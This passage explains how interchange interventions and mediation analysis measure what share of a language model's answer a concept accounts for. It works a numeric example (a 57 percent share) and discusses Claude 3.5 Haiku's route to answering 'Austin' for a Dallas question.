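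The fifth claim requires more than a high success rate. In an earlier example, "spider" added 4 points to the score of "8" and a direct association added 3, so exchanging the animal was enough to change the answer. If every question worked this way, the interchange accuracy would be 100 percent. But changing the clue itself would lower the score of "8" by 7 points, while changing only the animal lowers it by 4, so the concept accounts for 4/7, or 57 percent, of the effect.

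In mediation terms, the concept explains the whole effect only if the indirect effect equals the total effect. Researchers can measure both if they record scores and not just the top answer. For the Dallas question, where Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to use both "Texas" and a shortcut, these measurements would show how much the answer "Austin" depends on each route.
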